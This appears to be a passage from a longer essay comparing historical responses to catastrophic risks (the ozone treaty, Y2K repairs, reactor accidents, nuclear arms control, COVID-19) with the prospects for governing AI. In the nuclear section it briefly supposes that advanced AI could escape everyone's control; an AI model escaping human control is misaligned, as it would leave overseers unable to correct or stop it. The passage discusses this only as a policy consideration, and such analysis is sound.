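In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman, Oman, Stolarski and colleagues estimated what the treaty had prevented. Their computer model linked the atmosphere's chemistry, radiation and winds, so that ozone loss could change temperatures and winds, which could in turn change the ozone. They assumed that nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting substances and that production grew by 3% a year. This simulated "world avoided" had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, when the polar regions had very little ozone all year round. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern midlatitude summer.

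Some of the loss was sudden. In Newman and colleagues' simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing by 2058. The air there had slowly cooled until the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole could begin. Someone who measured only the ozone in that layer would have had decades of reassuring results before the collapse.

*It's official*, a post on a geoscience blog, points out that the simulation left out the effect of the extra CFCs on sea surface temperatures, although CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. A larger omission is that nobody in the simulated world reacts. People in Washington would have burned after about five minutes in the summer sun, and it is hard to believe that no government would have restricted CFCs by then. Like the standard run in *The Limits to Growth*, the simulation is a conditional forecast.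 It shows how bad unlimited production would have been, but it overstates what the 1987 treaty achieved if the alternative was a treaty ten or twenty years later. Such a delay would still have done lasting harm, because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century.

That persistence also explains why recovery takes so long. According to Steinbrecht (2026), concentrations of ozone-depleting substances have declined only slowly since about 2000. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later date for the recovery of the Antarctic hole, the 2070s. Down To Earth's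 *Repair delayed* (2026) warns that space debris and emissions of feedstocks, which are chemicals used to make other products, could delay global recovery by up to a decade.

The danger grew slowly, which gave governments time. A quantity that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and it grows by 47% in the 13 years that separated the 1974 paper from the treaty. At a doubling time of four months, AI task length grows by 47% in less than ten weeks.

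Luck also helped, because CFCs contain chlorine, which destroys ozone far less efficiently than bromine does. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world might have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s. Chemists would probably not have understood the cause in time.

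### Two digits for the year

Early programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. In 1999, a program could subtract a birth year of 65 from 99 and correctly find that someone was 34. A year later it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. A program with this fault might cancel a pension, reject a valid bank card or delete a new record because it seemed to be a century old. Some faults appeared before 2000. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

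The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about the year 2000 problem in 1971, but most organisations expected to replace their programs long before it mattered, and many never did. The warning reached a wide audience in September 1993, a little over six years before the deadline, when the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine *Computerworld*. Most large organisations began serious work only in the second half of the 1990s.

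Programmers had two main remedies: rewrite a program and its data to use four-digit years, or make the program read two-digit years differently, for example 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The second method was quicker, but it only postponed the fault. The work was tedious because someone had to find every date in millions of lines of old code, but programmers knew how to do it and could test the result by setting a computer's clock forward.

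The fixed deadline also helped, because managers could not argue that they might have more time. American regulators made listed companies report on their preparations, and in 1998 Congress gave legal protection to companies that shared information about faults and repairs. The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion. Both figures are rough, partly because many companies replaced old equipment that they would soon have replaced anyway.

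On 1 January 2000, power, telephones and banks kept working almost everywhere. The United States lost the ability to process images from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and some monitoring equipment at Japanese nuclear plants failed without endangering the reactors. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, did more harm by miscalculating the ages of pregnant women, which gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May.

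### Countries that did little

Many people concluded that the repairs had prevented a disaster. Others pointed out that Italy, Russia and many other countries had started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet also had few serious failures. Many small businesses and schools had done almost nothing. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most organisations could have fixed problems as they appeared, and should have reserved expensive checks for systems whose failure would be dangerous.

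The comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Some of the countries that spent little also depended less on computers, and more of their staff could still do the work by hand. Countries that started late could use tools and methods others had already tested. Most importantly, much of the software was the same everywhere. When an American supplier corrected a banking program, a bank in Rome could receive the correction in an ordinary update. Italy's low spending therefore does not mean that its computers went unrepaired.

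Quiggin's is still a good argument against the last and most cautious part of the spending. If the danger had been as great as some people warned, the late starters should have had at least a few major breakdowns, even with help from foreign suppliers. The repairs clearly prevented many faults, some in important systems, but there is no good evidence that they prevented the collapse of power grids or banking that some had predicted.

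### Why successful prevention is hard to prove

If a danger is real and people prevent it, the result looks much the same as if the danger had never existed. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the year 2000 problem was a serious threat and that it was a false alarm. If the threat was real, she gives the repairs a 90% chance of preventing a disaster. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the threat was real is

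0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

She started at 50%, so the quiet night has barely changed her estimate. She would learn more from a country that made no repairs. If a real threat left such a country only a 20% chance of escaping disaster, its escape would reduce her estimate to about 17%. But if foreign repairs raised that chance to 70%, her estimate would fall only to 41%. The argument about Italy therefore depends on how much Italy benefited from repairs in other countries, which nobody measured.

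The ozone case is easier to prove because scientists understand the chemistry and can check it against measurements. But the size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026) ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to the weather, in particular an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and reports that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals were still as high as in 2000.

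To separate the treaty's effect from the weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, looked for a pattern in the recovery. In models, falling levels of ozone-depleting substances increase ozone by particular amounts in particular months and at particular heights. Natural variation is unlikely to produce the same combination. The satellite data since 2005 matched the predicted pattern, which is strong evidence that the ban is working. The test required decades of measurements and a good theory of what recovery should look like, and the researchers published it 38 years after governments adopted the treaty.

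### Comparisons with AI

In a 2025 TED talk, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argued that a reckless race to build AI is not inevitable. He used the ozone hole as an example of a danger that people could have accepted as inevitable but chose to solve. The example shows that countries can agree to give up a profitable technology. Whether they could do the same with AI depends on how far the conditions that helped in 1987 are present now.

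One condition that helped the world phase out CFCs is partly present with AI. A small number of companies make the most capable systems, so regulators know whom to regulate. Finding a substitute is a bigger problem. People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas cooled their food, but people who want the most capable AI system want the thing that may be dangerous, unless developers can make it safe without making it less useful. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend entirely on AI, whereas CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business.

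Trade penalties might also work less well for AI. They succeeded against CFCs because a country gained little by staying outside the treaty. If AI gives a country a large economic or military advantage, *s* in the calculation above could be very large, and even a treaty that nearly every country had joined might not penalize the rest heavily enough. Competition between developers makes the problem harder.

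People have drawn different conclusions about AI from the year 2000 problem. Stefan Schubert saw it as an example of sleepwalk bias. The psychologist Steven Pinker treats it as mostly a false alarm. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he points to the countries and small businesses that made no preparations and had no trouble. He uses the episode to warn against fears of technological doom, including fears of an AI takeover, but grants that one false alarm does not make every warning false.

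Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects arguments of this kind in *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), a reply to people who compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. He argues that an example of a mistaken warning proves only that warnings can be mistaken, which nobody disputes, and that warnings that came true are just as easy to find. The objection applies equally to Pinker's example, but less to Schubert's use of the case, since he offered a tendency across many cases rather than a proof from one.

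Even if the repairs did prevent a disaster in 2000, the conditions were unusually favourable. Every organisation with a faulty program had its own reasons to fix it, and no company gained an advantage over its rivals by leaving the fault in place. Programmers knew what the fault was, how to correct it and exactly when it would matter, and they could test their repairs by setting a computer's clock forward. AI developers do not know when a system might become too dangerous to control, and they cannot test their safeguards against that moment in the same way.

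## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons: strong reactions with mixed results

The ozone treaty and the Y2K repairs addressed the danger that had alarmed people. The reactions to nuclear accidents and crises were also strong, but they did less about the larger danger. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulators made reactors safer, but power companies kept burning coal that nuclear power might have replaced, and coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union took steps to avoid an accidental war, but the world's stock of nuclear weapons more than doubled over the next 25 years.

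### Two reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, estimated that people nearby received on average about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

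Chernobyl was far worse. On 26 April 1986, operators at this power station in Soviet Ukraine switched off safety systems to run a test. The reactor was unstable at low power, and inserting the control rods at first sped up the reaction. Explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no full containment building. About 30 people died within months, and the authorities eventually moved about 350,000 people from their homes. In 2005, a group of UN agencies estimated that radiation would kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Estimates for all of Europe reach 16,000 deaths or more.

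Regulators reacted quickly to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for the rest of 1979, then required better control rooms, more training and evacuation plans. American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Soviet engineers modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, and within five months of that accident governments agreed on a convention requiring countries to report such accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990.

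Investors reacted too. Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis (1983) found that shares in utilities with nuclear plants fell more after the Three Mile Island accident than shares in other utilities. Three Mile Island's owner stopped paying dividends and came close to bankruptcy.

For reactor safety, this corrective feedback worked. No American reactor has had a comparable accident since, and the plants became more reliable. Around 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have at full power, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90%.

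### Orders had already collapsed

Carlsmith counts the decline of nuclear power as a case of restraint, but in the United States most of the fall in orders came before either accident. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 through 1978. They then ordered none for about 30 years and never finished any of the reactors ordered between 1974 and 1978.

Slower growth in demand was one reason. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, enough to double every ten years. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to less than half that rate, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. Construction was also becoming more expensive. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus looked at American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile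 Island. The cost per unit of capacity, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, nearly tripled between the reactors started at the beginning of that period and those started at the end.

The accident made things worse for plants still under construction. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor, but the county decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in the evacuation plan that the new rules required. The plant never operated commercially. Still, American utilities completed about 50 reactors after 1979, and the nuclear share of the country's electricity rose from 11% that year to 19% in 1990.

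Elsewhere, the effects of the accidents are harder to separate from those of other causes. Zsuzsanna Csereklyei (2014) compared construction starts in many countries and found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island and one from Chernobyl that faded with time. She therefore doubted that Chernobyl explains the long stagnation that followed. France, which had little oil or coal of its own, kept building after both accidents. Frightened societies seem to have given up nuclear power most readily where it was already a poor investment, so nuclear power is a weak precedent for giving up AI while it is profitable.

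### The coal burned instead

Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson (2007) estimated in *Electricity generation and health* that coal in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with about three for natural gas and fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about seven terawatt-hours a year. By these figures, generating that much electricity from coal kills about 170 people, so replacing 23 large reactors with coal would kill about 4,000 people in a single year, as many as the UN agencies expected Chernobyl to kill among those most exposed.

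Edson Severnini (2017) studied a case in which it was easy to trace what replaced nuclear power. In 1985, as the NRC was inspecting plants more strictly, the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down two nuclear power stations. It made up almost all the lost electricity with coal. Air pollution increased near the coal plants that raised their output the most, and average birth weight there fell by about 134 grams.

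Estimates for the whole world are much less certain. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang (2024) calculated that the slowdown in nuclear construction after Chernobyl took away about 318 million expected years of life worldwide through air pollution. The figure depends on how many reactors countries would have built without the accident, and what those reactors would have replaced. If Csereklyei is right that the accident's effect faded, the estimate is too high. Cancelling a plant that wasn't needed didn't lead to more coal burning, and replacing gas would have saved fewer lives than replacing coal. But even a small fraction of the estimate would exceed the harm from the radiation.

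A reactor accident happens at a particular time and place, which draws public attention to it. Deaths from coal smoke are scattered among millions of people, and doctors can rarely attribute a particular death to a power station. Voters and regulators therefore had stronger reasons to prevent another accident than to count the deaths from coal. People could react to AI in a similar way, for instance by restricting a chatbot that had harmed its users while developers continued to automate AI research.

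### The proposals of 1946

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was more ambitious than any that followed. In March 1946, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Its members thought inspecting national plants would not be enough, because the same plants could make fuel or bombs. If the authority alone could legally run such plants, any country that built or seized one would reveal its intentions, and other countries would have perhaps a year to respond.

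Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing ones first, then setting up controls.

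Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In December, a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

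*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute it to growing hostility between the two powers, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and manoeuvring in American politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead.

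Fairer terms probably would not have succeeded. In August 1945, before anyone proposed the plan, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he had spies inside the American project. More discouragingly, nearly everyone involved understood the danger, which Hiroshima had shown the whole world less than a year earlier, but they still could not agree on who should disarm first.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

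In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to war. Messages between their leaders took hours to encode, send and translate. In June 1963, the two countries agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", which went into service at the end of August. Earlier that month, they and Britain had signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. These agreements came eight to ten months after the crisis, which is very fast for international agreements.

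As with the ozone treaty, earlier work made the speed possible. Test-ban talks had begun in 1958, mainly because people feared the radioactive fallout from tests. The treaty dealt with that problem well, and the amount of radioactive carbon in the air soon began to fall. It did little to limit the weapons, because the two powers simply tested them underground. Their arsenals grew for more than 20 years, as estimates by Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris (2013) show:

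| Year | United States | Soviet Union | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 | 29,000 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,300 | 40,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 | 64,000 |

The Cuban missile crisis may even have encouraged the Soviet nuclear build-up. The Soviet Union had backed down from a position of weakness, and one of its diplomats reportedly told an American official that it would never let that happen again. But Soviet missile programmes were under way before 1962, so nobody can say how much of the growth the crisis caused.

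The number of weapons is also only a partial measure of the danger, which depends on both how likely a war is and how many people it would kill. If the hotline and more careful diplomacy halved the yearly chance of war while larger arsenals doubled the deaths a war would cause, expected deaths would stay the same. If these measures cut the chance to a quarter, expected deaths would halve despite the build-up. Nobody knows the real figures. The leaders of 1963 plausibly made war less likely, but a war that would kill hundreds of millions of people remained possible, and by the 1980s it would have been more destructive.

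### What people learn from a narrow escape

The Cuban crisis ended without a nuclear explosion. People can conclude from such an outcome either that disaster almost happened or that the system works. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have tested which conclusion people draw from near misses, events in which only chance prevented a failure.

In their first study, reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. As they and Peter Madsen describe in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2011), the manager was under time pressure and had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. Some participants read that the mission went well, others that the flaw caused a problem but the position of the sun happened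 to save the mission, and others that the spacecraft was lost. The manager's decisions were equally careless in all three versions. Participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and much lower after the failure.

Participants in another experiment drove a simulated rover on Mars. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and that driving through one carried a 40% risk of catastrophic wheel damage. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. In that group 75% chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups agreed that the risk of failure was 40%, but those who knew about the earlier storms were more comfortable with it. In Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies, the two groups' instructions differed only by a paragraph about near misses, which isolated the cause.

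It can be reasonable to worry less about a danger after surviving it. Suppose a driver thinks the risk that a storm will destroy her wheels is either 40% or 10%, and that both are equally likely, which gives an average risk of 25%. After three storms without damage, she should lower her estimate to about 17%. The participants had no such reason for reassurance, since they accepted the figure of 40% and still took the chance. With AI, nobody can give the true figure, so it will be hard to tell reasonable reassurance from the participants' mistake.

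Later experiments gave similar results for natural disasters. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both members of the public and risk experts bought less flood insurance after a near miss and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. But Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) found that a near miss made people less cautious about a hurricane if it had no bad consequences, but not if the description included something clearly negative. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable".

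People mostly made these choices in hypothetical situations or games, and they can behave differently outside the laboratory. Dillon mentions a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents, some of whom had evacuated in 1996 before a hurricane that struck North Carolina instead. When another hurricane approached later that summer, the false alarm had little influence on who left.

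Three Mile Island shows what can happen when an organisation ignores a near miss. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and somebody noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo warning that the next such incident might end worse, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

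Nuclear weapons have also had near misses. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Drollette quotes Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who told officials in 1963 that an explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". Yet *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014) observes that people commonly see the decades since 1945 as an era of successful non-use, especially in countries with nuclear weapons. Someone who counts each near miss as a success will feel safer after every one.

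### Krueger's argument that accidents are the wrong comparison

In 2026 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued that political leaders will treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power once they understand that it could kill everyone, including them. Many people who worry about AI instead expect governments to do nothing until an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl kills people. Krueger thinks this expectation compares AI to the wrong kind of disaster. Politicians could usually wait for an ordinary disaster before acting because it did not threaten their own lives. An AI catastrophe could threaten them, and it might come without a smaller disaster first.

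His best comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments recognised before anyone detonated one. He says that after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details. He thinks people mostly fail to act on AI because they haven't paid attention or don't understand the danger, and that public statements and less harmful incidents can change this.

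Krueger is right that governments can act on a danger they know only from theory. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939 warning that a bomb might be possible, and by the first test in July 1945 the United States had spent nearly $2 billion building one. But the first government grant was only $6,000, and the large programme began more than two years after the letter.

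The greater difficulty is how these governments responded once they took the danger seriously. American leaders feared that Germany would get a bomb first, so they built one. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill for international control, but they rejected the idea. The United States and the Soviet Union later failed to disarm because they disagreed over "details" that included who would give up weapons first and who would inspect whom. By the 1960s the leaders on both sides knew that a war could kill them and their families, but they kept adding weapons in the hope of deterring an attack.

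This hope may not carry over to AI. A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy because its owner controls it, and an AI system that nobody controls would not offer that protection. If leaders believed that advanced AI would escape everyone's control, each would have a selfish reason to stop building it even if the others continued, although stopping alone would not protect them from a rival's system. But a leader who thinks his country can keep control, and that a rival's system would give the rival power over him, has a reason to speed up. Fear of AI could therefore lead to a treaty if leaders mainly fear losing control of it, or to a faster race if they mainly fear a rival.

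One reader replied that Krueger expects too much from reasoning, arguing that most people's beliefs are largely emotional and change after something visceral rather than an abstract prediction. The history of 1946 supports this to some extent. Bohr's arguments failed in 1944, and governments seriously debated international control only after Hiroshima. The near-miss experiments also support it, because a description of harm changed what people did in a way that the probability alone did not.

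But the same reader thought that a concrete fictional scenario could provide a vivid warning without a real disaster. In 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The film was at most a small part of the reason, since the treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader who wanted to cut military spending.

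### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Several of the differences Hatz collects suggest that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one use, AI has uses throughout the economy, so a ban would cost far more. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI. Inspectors can look for uranium and large plants, but software is easy to hide and copy. Countries also disagree about how dangerous AI is, in contrast to the shared alarm after Hiroshima. This last difference weakens Krueger's comparison most, because his first step, getting leaders to see the danger, has largely yet to happen.

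Some researchers therefore propose controlling the advanced chips used to train AI, much as governments control uranium. The chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and once someone releases or steals a trained model, others can run it without repeating the training. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, is more hopeful, arguing that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear ones, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

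The nuclear agreements also differ in how much trust they required. The hotline required very little, since both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war and neither had to give up any weapons. An incident channel like the one in the US-China AI dialogue of September 2026 is a similarly modest step. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, signed 23 years after the first bomb, required more of its members. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

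## COVID-19: people changed their behaviour faster than institutions prepared

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London calculated in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID19 mortality and healthcare demand* that the disease would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody reacted to it. But people began staying away from shops within weeks, often before any law required it, and companies developed vaccines in less than a year. Even so, at least 20 million people died worldwide, and governments have been slow to prepare for the next pandemic.

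The Imperial model simulated people meeting at home, school, work and elsewhere. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and that about 0.9% of those infected would die. If nobody reacted at all, the virus eventually infected 81% of the population in the model. Ferguson and colleagues called that lack of reaction unlikely, and they expected people to change their behaviour even without orders. They also calculated that if the sick isolated themselves, their households quarantined and the elderly kept their distance, deaths would fall by about half, to around 250,000 in Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States.

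The forecast helped persuade the British and American governments to adopt stricter measures, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 charts that helped change coronavirus policy in the UK and US* (2020). Nine days later, Ferguson told members of parliament that British deaths might stay below 20,000. Many people thought he had retracted the earlier forecast, but Truth or Fiction (2020) explained that he had not. The lower figure assumed a lockdown, and the original report had given a range of 5,600 to 48,000 deaths under strict measures, as *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* notes. The lower figure was too optimistic, because British hospitals alone had recorded 20,000 deaths a month later.

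### How fewer contacts flatten the curve

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. A simple formula is

*R* = *R*₀ × *c* × *s*,

where *R*₀ is the value at the start, *c* is the number of contacts as a share of the normal number, and *s* is the share of people who can still catch the disease. If *R*₀ is 2.4 and everyone can catch it, *R* falls below 1 once *c* is below 1/2.4, or about 42%. People must therefore cut their contacts by about 58% to make the epidemic shrink.

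Smaller cuts help too. The table uses a textbook model in which people mix at random and keep their contacts at the reduced level throughout:

| Cut in contacts | *R* at the start | Infected at the same time, at the peak | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 22% | 88% |
| 20% | 1.92 | 14% | 77% |
| 40% | 1.44 | 5% | 54% |
| 60% | 0.96 | No large epidemic | No large epidemic |

A 40% cut lowers the peak by about three quarters but the total by only about two fifths. A lower peak still saves lives, because hospitals can treat more of the patients if they don't all arrive at once.

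People stay at home when deaths rise and go out again when deaths fall, so *R* can hover around 1 for months while people keep dying. They also react late if they wait for deaths nearby, because someone who dies of COVID usually caught it about three weeks earlier. If infections double every five days, they grow about 18-fold in three weeks. Ferguson said in June 2020 that locking Britain down a week earlier would have at least halved deaths.

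### Fear emptied the shops before the law did

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) asked how much of the change in the United States was voluntary. They used location data from almost 45 million mobile phones, about a tenth of those in the country, to count visits to more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. Visits fell by 60% from the start of March to the middle of April 2020. Visits to theatres fell by 99%, while visits to shops that sold outdoor power equipment rose slightly.

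To separate the effect of fear from that of legal orders, the two economists compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the Mississippi in Iowa, were not. Visits to businesses fell sharply on both sides of such borders, and legal orders explained only about 7 points of the 60-percentage-point drop. A cruder calculation that ignored local fear made the orders' effect look roughly ten times as large.

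Other results suggest that people stayed away out of fear. Visits began to fall before most of the orders, and they fell further in counties with more COVID deaths. Customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones. Visits dropped by about 8% when governments imposed an order and rose by only about 5% when they repealed it.

The Imperial team's own estimate of lives saved by government measures seems to contradict this, but it also counts lives saved by what people would have done anyway. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports the team's estimate that lockdowns and similar measures saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020. The team compared the real death toll with that of a simulated world in which nobody changed their behaviour.

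Goolsbee and Syverson's method probably errs in the other direction. National advice, or news of an order in the next state, would have kept people at home on both sides of a border, and their comparison counts that as voluntary. They also measured visits to businesses, and infections don't necessarily fall in proportion to visits. Their study is strong evidence that many Americans acted before anyone forced them to, but it doesn't show how many of the lives saved were due to voluntary caution rather than legal orders.

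### A strong reaction and at least 20 million deaths

Imperial College London's *Coronavirus pandemic could have caused 40 million deaths if left unchecked* (2020) estimated that COVID-19 could have killed 40 million people in 2020 if nobody had taken preventive measures. The World Health Organization (WHO) later estimated that about 4.5 million more people died that year than normal. If the Imperial estimate is even roughly right, the reaction to the pandemic prevented or postponed most of those deaths.

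The change in behaviour did not prevent a catastrophe. The pandemic's second year, 2021, was deadlier than its first, with about 10 million excess deaths, even though vaccines already existed. New variants spread faster, many people had gone back to seeing others, and poorer countries waited for doses. The Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* reports that the pandemic caused at least 20 million deaths and more than $10 trillion in economic losses.

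Some people could not protect themselves by staying at home. Nurses and bus drivers had to go to work, and residents of nursing homes depended on staff who came and went. In the pandemic's first year, residents and staff of long-term care homes accounted for about a third of American COVID deaths.

If a forecast leaves out how people would react, there is good reason to think its death toll is too high. Concluding that the outcome would be tolerable also requires an estimate of how much harm would remain after people react. COVID was the deadliest pandemic in a century even though people changed their behaviour.

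### Warnings before 2020

Governments had plenty of warning. SARS, caused by a related virus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. An influenza pandemic followed in 2009, and Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016.

South Korea learned from a smaller outbreak. In 2015 another coronavirus disease, MERS, killed 38 people there, and the government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly and officials could trace contacts. South Korea had about 900 COVID deaths by the end of 2020, or 18 per million people, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States. Early testing clearly helped, though the country's preparations were not the only reason for the difference.

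The United States handed out about 85 million protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never replaced most of them. In 2016, British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic and concluded that the country could not cope with one. In 2019, an international index nevertheless ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries.

### What governments have done since

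WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but have yet to agree on the hardest part, an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), poorer countries want guaranteed vaccines in return for sharing samples and genetic data. Richer countries have accepted that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they fear that attaching contracts to the data would slow research.

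Countries missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush in September. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Governments can't begin ratifying the agreement before then. The United States has left WHO and is making its own deals with individual countries, offering health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher in Geneva, told KBIA that such deals were like termites in the wood of a house others were trying to build.

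Governments have spent far less on preparation than experts recommended. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which opened that September, raised a total of about $2 billion in its first round. President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, but Congress did not provide it. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled almost $500 million in projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that was ready first in 2020. There has been some progress, as WHO now has a centre in Berlin that watches for outbreaks and supports a programme in South Africa that helps other countries make mRNA vaccines.

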